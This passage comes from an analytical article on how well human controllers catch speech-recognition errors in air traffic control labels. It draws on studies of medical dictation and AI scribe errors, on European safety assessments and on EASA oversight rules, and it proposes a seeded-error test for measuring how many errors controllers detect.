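| Share of errors that were clinically significant | 5.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
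| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists removed 94% of the software's errors, and doctors removed 29% of the rest. Doctors did better with clinically significant errors, removing 20 of 41 (49%). These are net figures, because editing can also add errors.

Some of the surviving errors looked ordinary. One signed note described a "grown mass" instead of a groin mass. Another listed the painkiller oxycodone every four hours but left out that the patient should take it only as needed. The software had dropped that instruction, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

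The difference between 94% and 29% exaggerates how much better the transcriptionists were. Doctors saw only the errors that one careful reader had already missed, and they may have noticed trivial ones without bothering to fix them. The researchers also consulted the transcriptionist's text when they prepared the correct version, so they may have copied some of its mistakes.

Some doctors, however, seem to have barely read what they signed. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the doctor to replace. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Some doctors may have seen the marks but been unable to replace them because they had forgotten the word, since half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature and one waited 146 days.

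Colleagues could read the notes before they were signed, so an error could mislead someone before the doctor had reviewed it. Although the notes needed a signature, in this respect the arrangement was closer to act-then-undo than to explicit approval.

Doctors also removed a larger share of the remaining errors from office notes (59%) than from discharge summaries and surgical reports (17%). The study does not explain this difference, but it is a reason not to assume that any single correction rate applies to doctors in general.

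Many doctors now dictate directly into the record and correct the text themselves, which is closer to a controller's situation. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian study in which emergency doctors made 4.3 times as many errors with speech recognition as with keyboard and mouse, and took 18% longer. For controllers in Vienna, speech support reduced errors and manual work, probably because they had skipped many manual entries and the software had to recognize only a limited set of commands.

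### What AI scribes leave out and make up

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the note. Because it selects and rewrites what people said, it can leave out something important or add a statement nobody made, even if it transcribes every word correctly. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, warns that such drafts read fluently but can contain omissions and invented statements serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

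In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes with scripts based on 11 real consultations. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud and then looked for errors in the drafts. They found 127 errors in 44 drafts, an average of 2.9 per draft, and 31 drafts contained at least one. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. A 2025 study of five scribes, led by Taylor Anderson, a doctor at Oregon Health & Science University, found a similar average of 3.0 errors per case, according to Federal Practitioner.

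Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors to spot, because the doctor has to recall what is missing but only has to recognize a false statement. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The residents in their study found many omissions, but they had read the dialogue themselves and knew to look for errors, and nobody counted the errors they missed.

A larger audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), found a different mix of errors. It gave 142 consultations to three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of other AI reviewers tried to refute each important one. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes. Omissions made up only 23% of the confirmed errors, while additions made up 29% and wrong statements 33%.

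Notes from two of the three scribes included invented physical examinations, which could not have taken place because the doctor and patient were talking by telephone. In another case, a doctor mentioned a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. Software that listens to air traffic controllers could make a similar error, because it also has to handle self-corrections.

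Error counts from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the reviewer's standard. Fox and colleagues' AI reviewers confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

Two clinicians also checked samples of the results. They agreed with 32 of 33 confirmed errors, but they also accepted as genuine all 13 suspected errors in their sample that the panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that nearly all the suspected errors were real or that clinicians tend to accept whatever a system flags. A controller could likewise accept a false warning about a correct entry.

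Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves, so errors in AI scribes' drafts do not prove that the scribes make records worse. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's own comparison, which found invented statements in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) describes a test with five standardized cases, in which notes from 11 AI scribes received lower quality scores than notes from 18 people. The Vienna trial compared labels after controllers had corrected them, so the equivalent medical comparison would be between signed notes written with and without an AI scribe.

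### How much doctors change

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 volunteer doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The doctors rated 356 of their own drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented statements in 11.5%, and details wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

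The scribe's supplier also measured editing in 960 notes. Doctors changed 9% of the words in the median note and nothing in 14.9% of the notes. They may have read the unedited notes and seen nothing to fix, since they found no problem in 68% of the drafts they rated. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, but heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking, because a doctor may prefer different wording.

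If the 5.3% rate applied to the whole pilot, about 400 drafts contained a potentially serious error. The results do not show how many of these errors remained in the signed notes. Finding out would require comparing those notes with recordings of the consultations, much as the Vienna researchers compared labels with the radio.

Surveys of doctors have the same limitation. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who used scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% corrected a tenth or less. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reports that, among 279 doctors, some needed to make few changes and others found the editing a burden.

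Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg concluded in *From authoring to editing* (October 2026) that published evaluations of AI scribes had concentrated on time and workload and did not show whether clinicians were catching errors in the notes. Yet *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that official guidance on AI scribes treats the clinician's verification as the central safeguard. Some errors do get past clinicians. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found wrong drug names and diagnoses in the records of Britain's public health service.

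### Tests with planted errors

Planting errors in reports measures detection more directly, because the researchers know how many there are to find. *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test with six radiologists. Researchers put 150 errors, including omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right, into 100 of 200 reports. Two senior radiologists caught an average of 89.3%, and the four less senior doctors caught 80.0%.

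These readers had one task and knew they were looking for errors. They also worked slowly compared with a controller. The fastest spent 25.1 seconds per report, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. The readers still missed between one error in nine and one in five. Zhou and colleagues' two annotators, whose job was to mark every error in the dictated notes, did no better. In a sample of 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of the errors that only one of them marked were minor.

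Another test used errors of medical judgment, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, built a collection of clinical texts, about half of which contained one planted error. Two doctors who had not written the texts reviewed 569 of them. One judged correctly whether a text contained an error 80% of the time and the other 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. These figures also count correct texts recognized as correct, so they don't show what share of the errors the doctors caught.

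The MEDEC doctors were in a similar position to a colleague who reads a radar label later and does not know what the controller said. But in the real hospital notes, the doctors had more evidence of an error, because each planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A radar label that shows flight level 110 instead of 120 may contradict nothing else on the screen.

This redundancy also makes notes easier for software to check. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, improved GPT-5's instructions and raised its accuracy on the MEDEC texts from 66.9% to 78.5%, close to that of the better of the two doctors. A language model can detect that a drug does not suit the diagnosis without access to the consultation, but it could not detect most wrong altitudes in the same way.

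### Which findings apply to controllers

A controller is more like a doctor who dictates notes than one who uses an AI scribe, but works at a different pace from both.

| | Controller | Doctor who dictates | Doctor with an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose words the software processes | The controller's | The doctor's | The doctor's and the patient's |
| What there is to check | A few values or a taxi route | About 450 words in the median recording | A newly written note |
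| Usual delay before the check | Seconds | Often a day | Often hours |
| Another person who may check first | Sometimes a second controller | Sometimes a transcriptionist | Usually nobody |
| How long an error may last | Often minutes | Years | Years |

Doctors have more time for each check, but they also have much more to read. The notes in Zhou and colleagues' study still contained one clinically significant error per 2,700 words after the transcriptionist's corrections. A doctor reading 240 words a minute would reach one about every 11 minutes. A controller checking one value per second would reach a wrong value after about 40 seconds at the Vienna software's error rate. Doctors therefore have more reason to skim, and their correction rates can't be used as estimates for controllers.

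Controllers should notice missing entries more easily than doctors notice omissions in a note, because a controller only has to remember a command from a few seconds ago. A doctor who reviews a scribe's draft hours later has to recall a whole conversation, including what the patient said. But by the revised count, missing values still made up about two-thirds of the errors left in the Vienna labels, so a fresh memory did not solve the problem.

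For a control center considering a second checker, the transcriptionists' 94% is a poor forecast of what a second controller would catch. The transcriptionists removed most of the software's errors, but they had a recording to replay and no patients to see. The median note also took an hour to come back, by which time most entries in a radar label would be obsolete. A second controller could respond quickly enough, but would usually have other work and might have heard the command only once.

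Patients who read their notes provide another check, which controllers lack because pilots never see the radar label. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported finding a mistake, and 40% of those who found one considered it serious.

A wrong diagnosis can stay in a record for years, while a wrong altitude in an aircraft's label often lasts only until the next command. The diagnosis therefore has more time to do harm, but patients and other doctors also have more chances to find it.

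## How much can a safety case rely on the controller's check?

A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Two published assessments support such a case for automatic entry, one for approach and en route control and one for the Frankfurt apron. Both found the risk acceptable, but they relied on experts to judge how much harm an error would do and how readily controllers would notice it. No trial has measured how many errors controllers notice. The only related result is that controllers in Vienna corrected about half of the software's failures.

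### How a European safety assessment works

European law requires a safety assessment at the design stage before a new technology enters air traffic control. The assessment must show that the change leaves the operation at least as safe as before. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues used SESAR's method, which looks separately at the risks a system reduces when it works and the risks it adds when it fails. Their paper concentrates on failures:

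1. Experts walk through each use of the system and list the hazards.
2. They describe what each hazard would do to the controller's work and to aircraft, and assign it a severity class.
3. The class sets the highest tolerable frequency.
4. The experts trace the causes of each hazard and write design requirements to control them.
5. Trials provide evidence that the design meets the requirements.

| Severity class | Possible effect | Highest tolerable frequency |
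|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident | 1 in 1,000,000,000 flight hours |
| 2 | Serious incident | 1 in 1,000,000 flight hours |
| 3 | Major incident | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| 4 | Significant incident | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| 5 | No immediate effect on safety | No limit |

### Eight hazards without a safety target

Three controllers met with safety experts and the system's designers in a workshop to set the severity of the eight hazards. They concluded that none, from delayed output to commands shown for the wrong flight, had a significant effect on safety. The assessment therefore set no maximum frequency for any of them and based its requirements on what controllers needed to work comfortably.

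This judgment made a large difference. The Vienna software produced about 11 wrong label commands per hour of a controller's work. Assuming a controller handles ten aircraft at a time, that hour covers ten flight hours, so the software produced roughly one wrong command per flight hour. That rate would have been about a thousand times the limit for class 4, the mildest class that has a limit.

Controllers using the mouse left about eight false values an hour in the labels, so manual entry would have failed almost as badly. If errors are as common in ordinary operations, a typical wrong entry must do little harm, which supports the workshop's judgment. But a single hazard, "wrong command", covers both a speed that is ten knots off and a false altitude that makes an occupied level look free. The false altitude could be far more serious, even if it is rare.

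The descriptions of the effects are also optimistic. In them, the controller enters a missed command by hand and corrects a wrong one, which is possible only if the controller notices the error.

The assessment includes one more serious outcome, in which the controller gives a clearance to a wrongly highlighted aircraft. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues expect existing monitoring aids to stop such events from escalating, but they acknowledge that if speech recognition feeds other safety tools, someone must assess how the systems interact.

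### What the requirements leave out

The software had to recognize more than 85% of controllers' commands and get fewer than 2.5% wrong. It had to deliver a callsign within one second of the end of a transmission, and 99.9% of its other output within two seconds. Controllers had to be able to correct or reject a value and to switch the software off. The paper's requirements don't include a minimum share of errors that controllers must catch.

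A system could therefore meet the recognition requirement and still leave the labels no better than manual entry. If it recognizes 85% of commands, it fails on 15%, twice the share in Vienna. If controllers correct 54% of those failures, as they did in Vienna, 6.9% of commands stay wrong or missing. The revised count for manual entry with the mouse was 7.0%.

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues conclude that the prototypes met the requirements, but some of the evidence is thin. The Vienna software easily passed the 85% limit, but its error rate was just within the other limit for label commands alone (2.4%) and just over it for all commands (2.8%). The software was also supposed to recognize all common command types about equally well, but it failed on 11% of speed commands, compared with 7.5% of label commands overall. The paper's evidence of timeliness in Vienna is the controllers' average rating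 of 8.5 out of 10, which can't show whether 99.9% of outputs arrived within two seconds.

### Is it enough to do better than the mouse?

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues have a strong reply to doubts about the human check, which is that controllers leave more errors when they enter everything by hand. Since the assessment must show only that safety has not fallen, this comparison is central to their case. It also makes it possible to estimate how much the case depends on the check:

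**share controllers must correct = 1 − (error rate with manual entry ÷ failure rate of the software)**

| What counts as an error | Manual entry | Software before the check | Share controllers must correct to match manual entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, first count | 11.7% | 7.5% | None |
| All errors, revised count | 7.0% | 7.5% | 7% |
| All errors, without commands that controllers usually skip | 4.6% | 7.5% | 39% |
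| False values only, first count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 29% |

These figures are rough because the two kinds of count don't match exactly, and the third row assumes the software fails equally often on the remaining commands. In Vienna, controllers corrected 54% of all failures and about the same share of false values, so speech support does better than the mouse in every row.

If every missing heading counts as an error, the safety case hardly depends on the controller's check. If only real mistakes count, however, the advantage disappears once controllers correct fewer than 39% of failures. Their correction rate could fall that far after months of routine use, which the trial did not cover. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues say the safety assessment must continue with operational data once the system is in service.

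The proposals to guide controllers' attention and to compare labels with data from the aircraft are sensible, but the paper presents them as future research, not as requirements for a system that enters service now.

### How Frankfurt scored the chance of noticing

The Frankfurt team used a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, in which experts list the ways each function of the software could fail. The team considered errors in function, timing, sequence and data handling, and looked for 26 common causes as well as specific ones, such as a misrecognized callsign. It scored each failure on a ten-step scale for severity, likelihood and the chance that someone would detect it in time.

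The scores are combined into a risk priority number, usually by multiplying them:

**risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of timely detection**

A detection score of 1 means someone will almost certainly notice the failure in time, and 10 means almost nobody will. In an invented example, the software can assign a taxi route to the wrong aircraft, and the experts score this 6 for severity and 5 for likelihood. They have decided to act on any number above 100.

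| Experts' view of detection | Detection score | Risk priority number | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers nearly always notice | 2 | 60 | No |
| Controllers notice about half the time | 5 | 150 | Yes |
| Controllers seldom notice | 8 | 240 | Yes |

The software is equally good in all three rows, but an optimistic estimate of how often the controller notices errors is enough to remove the need for a safeguard. The scores also understate the difference in unnoticed errors. If a score of 2 means the controller notices 95% of errors and a 5 means 50%, ten times as many errors go unnoticed in the second row as in the first, but the risk priority number is only two and a half times as high.

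In Frankfurt, no failure scored high enough to require action, so the team dropped its plan for approval steps. According to *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, the result also made it unnecessary to sort recognized commands into good and bad ones. Because the paper's account of the result gives no individual scores, readers cannot tell whether assuming that controllers notice fewer errors would have changed the outcome.

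The paper relies on the controller to catch errors that pass the plausibility rules, and points out that controllers repeatedly train to expect errors by people and machines. That training is a reason to trust them more than students in a laboratory. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that people still miss some errors after training, though fewer.

The team dealt with overconfidence more convincingly by asking what could happen if nobody corrected an error. If the consequences are acceptable, the safety case doesn't need the controller's check. They may well be acceptable on the apron, where aircraft move slowly and controllers are not responsible for runways. One controller said the worst result of a wrong entry would be a false alarm.

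However, the simulated system had no automatic alerts that could give false alarms. According to the same paper, European rules will require more alerting functions, especially on the apron, and controllers will have to make more entries to support them. Once alerts depend on these entries, the team would have to repeat its analysis. The team expects different results for systems with alerts or for controllers responsible for runways.

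### What a quiet simulation can prove

Simulations this short cannot show directly that incidents are rare. With ten aircraft at a time, the 14 hours of speech support in Vienna cover about 140 flight hours. If no incident occurs in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one in 47 flight hours (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below one in 1,000 flight hours, researchers would need about 3,000 flight hours without an incident, or more than 500 runs like those in Vienna. The scenarios would also have to include emergencies, which the Vienna trial left out.

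A safety case therefore has to estimate the steps that lead to an incident and multiply them:

**incidents per flight hour = wrong entries per flight hour × share unnoticed × chance that an unnoticed error causes an incident**

Suppose the software makes one wrong entry per flight hour, and the limit is one incident in 1,000 flight hours. If controllers notice half of the wrong entries, no more than one in 500 of the unnoticed entries may lead to an incident. If they notice 90%, one in 100 may. A check that catches half of the errors only halves the risk, so the rest of the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as independent alerts or the short time most entries stay in effect. Nobody has measured how often an unnoticed entry leads to an incident.

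### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. At level 1 they assist people, at level 2 they act automatically under human oversight, and at level 3 they operate with little or no human intervention. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues place speech recognition for controllers at the lower end of level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming. Issue 2 of EASA's AI Concept Paper (EASA, 2024) gives guidance for levels 1 and 2. The 2023 safety assessment did not examine whether the AI was trustworthy in EASA's sense, so it can't show that such a system follows this guidance.

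In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust a system's output too much or too little. It said the human role must be workable and include training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" Neither the Vienna nor the Frankfurt trial provides a good answer for abnormal operations.

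The same paper has a useful principle for AI tools that aviation organizations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA did not write this about radar labels, but it fits them well. A controller's memory is independent of the software, but a check that corrects half of the errors is not full verification.

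The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also addresses over-reliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that Article 14 requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest demand, because a controller who is aware of automation bias can still read 100 as 200.

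The Act affects aviation mainly through changes to the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA has begun to write the detailed rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that they cover human factors as well as technical assurance and ethics, and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* called NPA 2025-07 the first comprehensive attempt to regulate AI across all aviation sectors. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that EASA has moved over-reliance from its ethics assessment to its human factors work, where designers are more likely to treat it as a problem they have to solve.

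In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which adds level 3 systems, including some that operate with no person present.

| Document | What it contributes | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 | Safety assessment of changes to air traffic services | Binding |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight and awareness of automation bias | Law, applied to aviation through aviation rules |
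| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance on levels 1 and 2 | Published guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal |
| Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Guidance extended to level 3 | Draft, with comments due by August 12 |

EASA has not yet adopted specific rules for air traffic control. Its rulemaking plan lists the regulations on air traffic services and controller licensing among those affected. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation. Until EASA adopts them, a provider's main legal duty is the general safety assessment, so the provider and its national authority decide how much evidence that controllers notice errors is enough.

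### The missing test

The most useful evidence would come from seeded errors, which researchers put into the labels on purpose. In a simulator, a program between the speech software and the display could occasionally change a correct value, delete it, or move it to an aircraft with a similar callsign, recording each change. The simulated pilot would still follow the spoken instruction, as a real one would.

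The number of errors required depends on the expected result and the precision wanted:

**errors needed = 1.96² × d × (1 − d) ÷ m²**

where d is the share that controllers detect and m is the margin of error. To estimate a detection rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need about 138 independent errors. The software made about 6.4 wrong entries in each 35-minute Vienna run, so 22 runs would provide that many. If the true rate is closer to 50%, the same precision takes 384 errors, or 60 runs.

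The Vienna trial had 24 runs with speech support and about 153 wrong entries, so it would have been just large enough for the first estimate if the researchers had recorded what controllers noticed and the errors had been independent. But they were not independent, because some controllers check more carefully than others. A standard correction multiplies the number of errors by

**1 + (n − 1) × r**

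where n is the number of errors each controller sees and r measures how similar one controller's results are to each other. If r is 0.1, an assumed value, and each controller works two runs, the test needs about 300 errors and 24 controllers. With 12 controllers, no number of runs would be enough. They could provide the equivalent of at most 120 independent errors, because further runs reveal more about the same 12 people but nothing about anyone else.

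The test should give a separate result for each type of error, because controllers could do well on average and still often miss a dangerous type. Commands entered in the wrong aircraft's label are probably among the hardest errors to notice, but at the Vienna callsign error rate, a controller might meet only one per run. Collecting 138 of them would take about 138 runs, but adding two seeded errors of this type to every run would reduce that to 46. The software already failed about 20 times per run, so two more failures would hardly change how reliable it seemed to the controller.

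A small test can also make the detection rate look better than it is. If controllers catch all ten wrong-label errors in a test, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%. A safety case should use the lower figure.

Comparing the labels with the record of seeded errors shows which errors controllers corrected. To find out whether controllers noticed the others, researchers could end each run a few seconds after a seeded error, blank the screen, and ask the controller what the label had shown and what the controller had said. They could ask only once per run, because a controller who expected the question would check more carefully. Eye tracking would add evidence about the errors they didn't ask about.

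The same controllers should take the test when they first use the system and again after several months of daily work. Some runs should include an emergency, or traffic heavy enough that controllers fall behind. Researchers should also count how often controllers change a correct value, since a controller who distrusts every entry will catch many errors but create new ones.

Seeded errors don't belong in live operations, because colleagues and monitoring tools use the same labels. The Frankfurt team suggests starting with a shadow mode, in which the software processes real radio traffic without affecting the system in use. This would measure the software's errors but not how well controllers check, because controllers would have no entries to correct. Once the system is in service, a provider can use recordings to count the natural errors that controllers leave in place.

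*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies this kind of monitoring to air traffic control. It warns that the people who oversee compliance may lack the information to know when to intervene, and suggests tamper-proof logs and tools for replaying incidents. For automatic entry, a useful log would link each value to the recording of the command and to any later correction. If the share of failures that controllers corrected fell from 54% toward 39%, the log would warn the provider before an incident that the labels were losing their advantage over manual entry.
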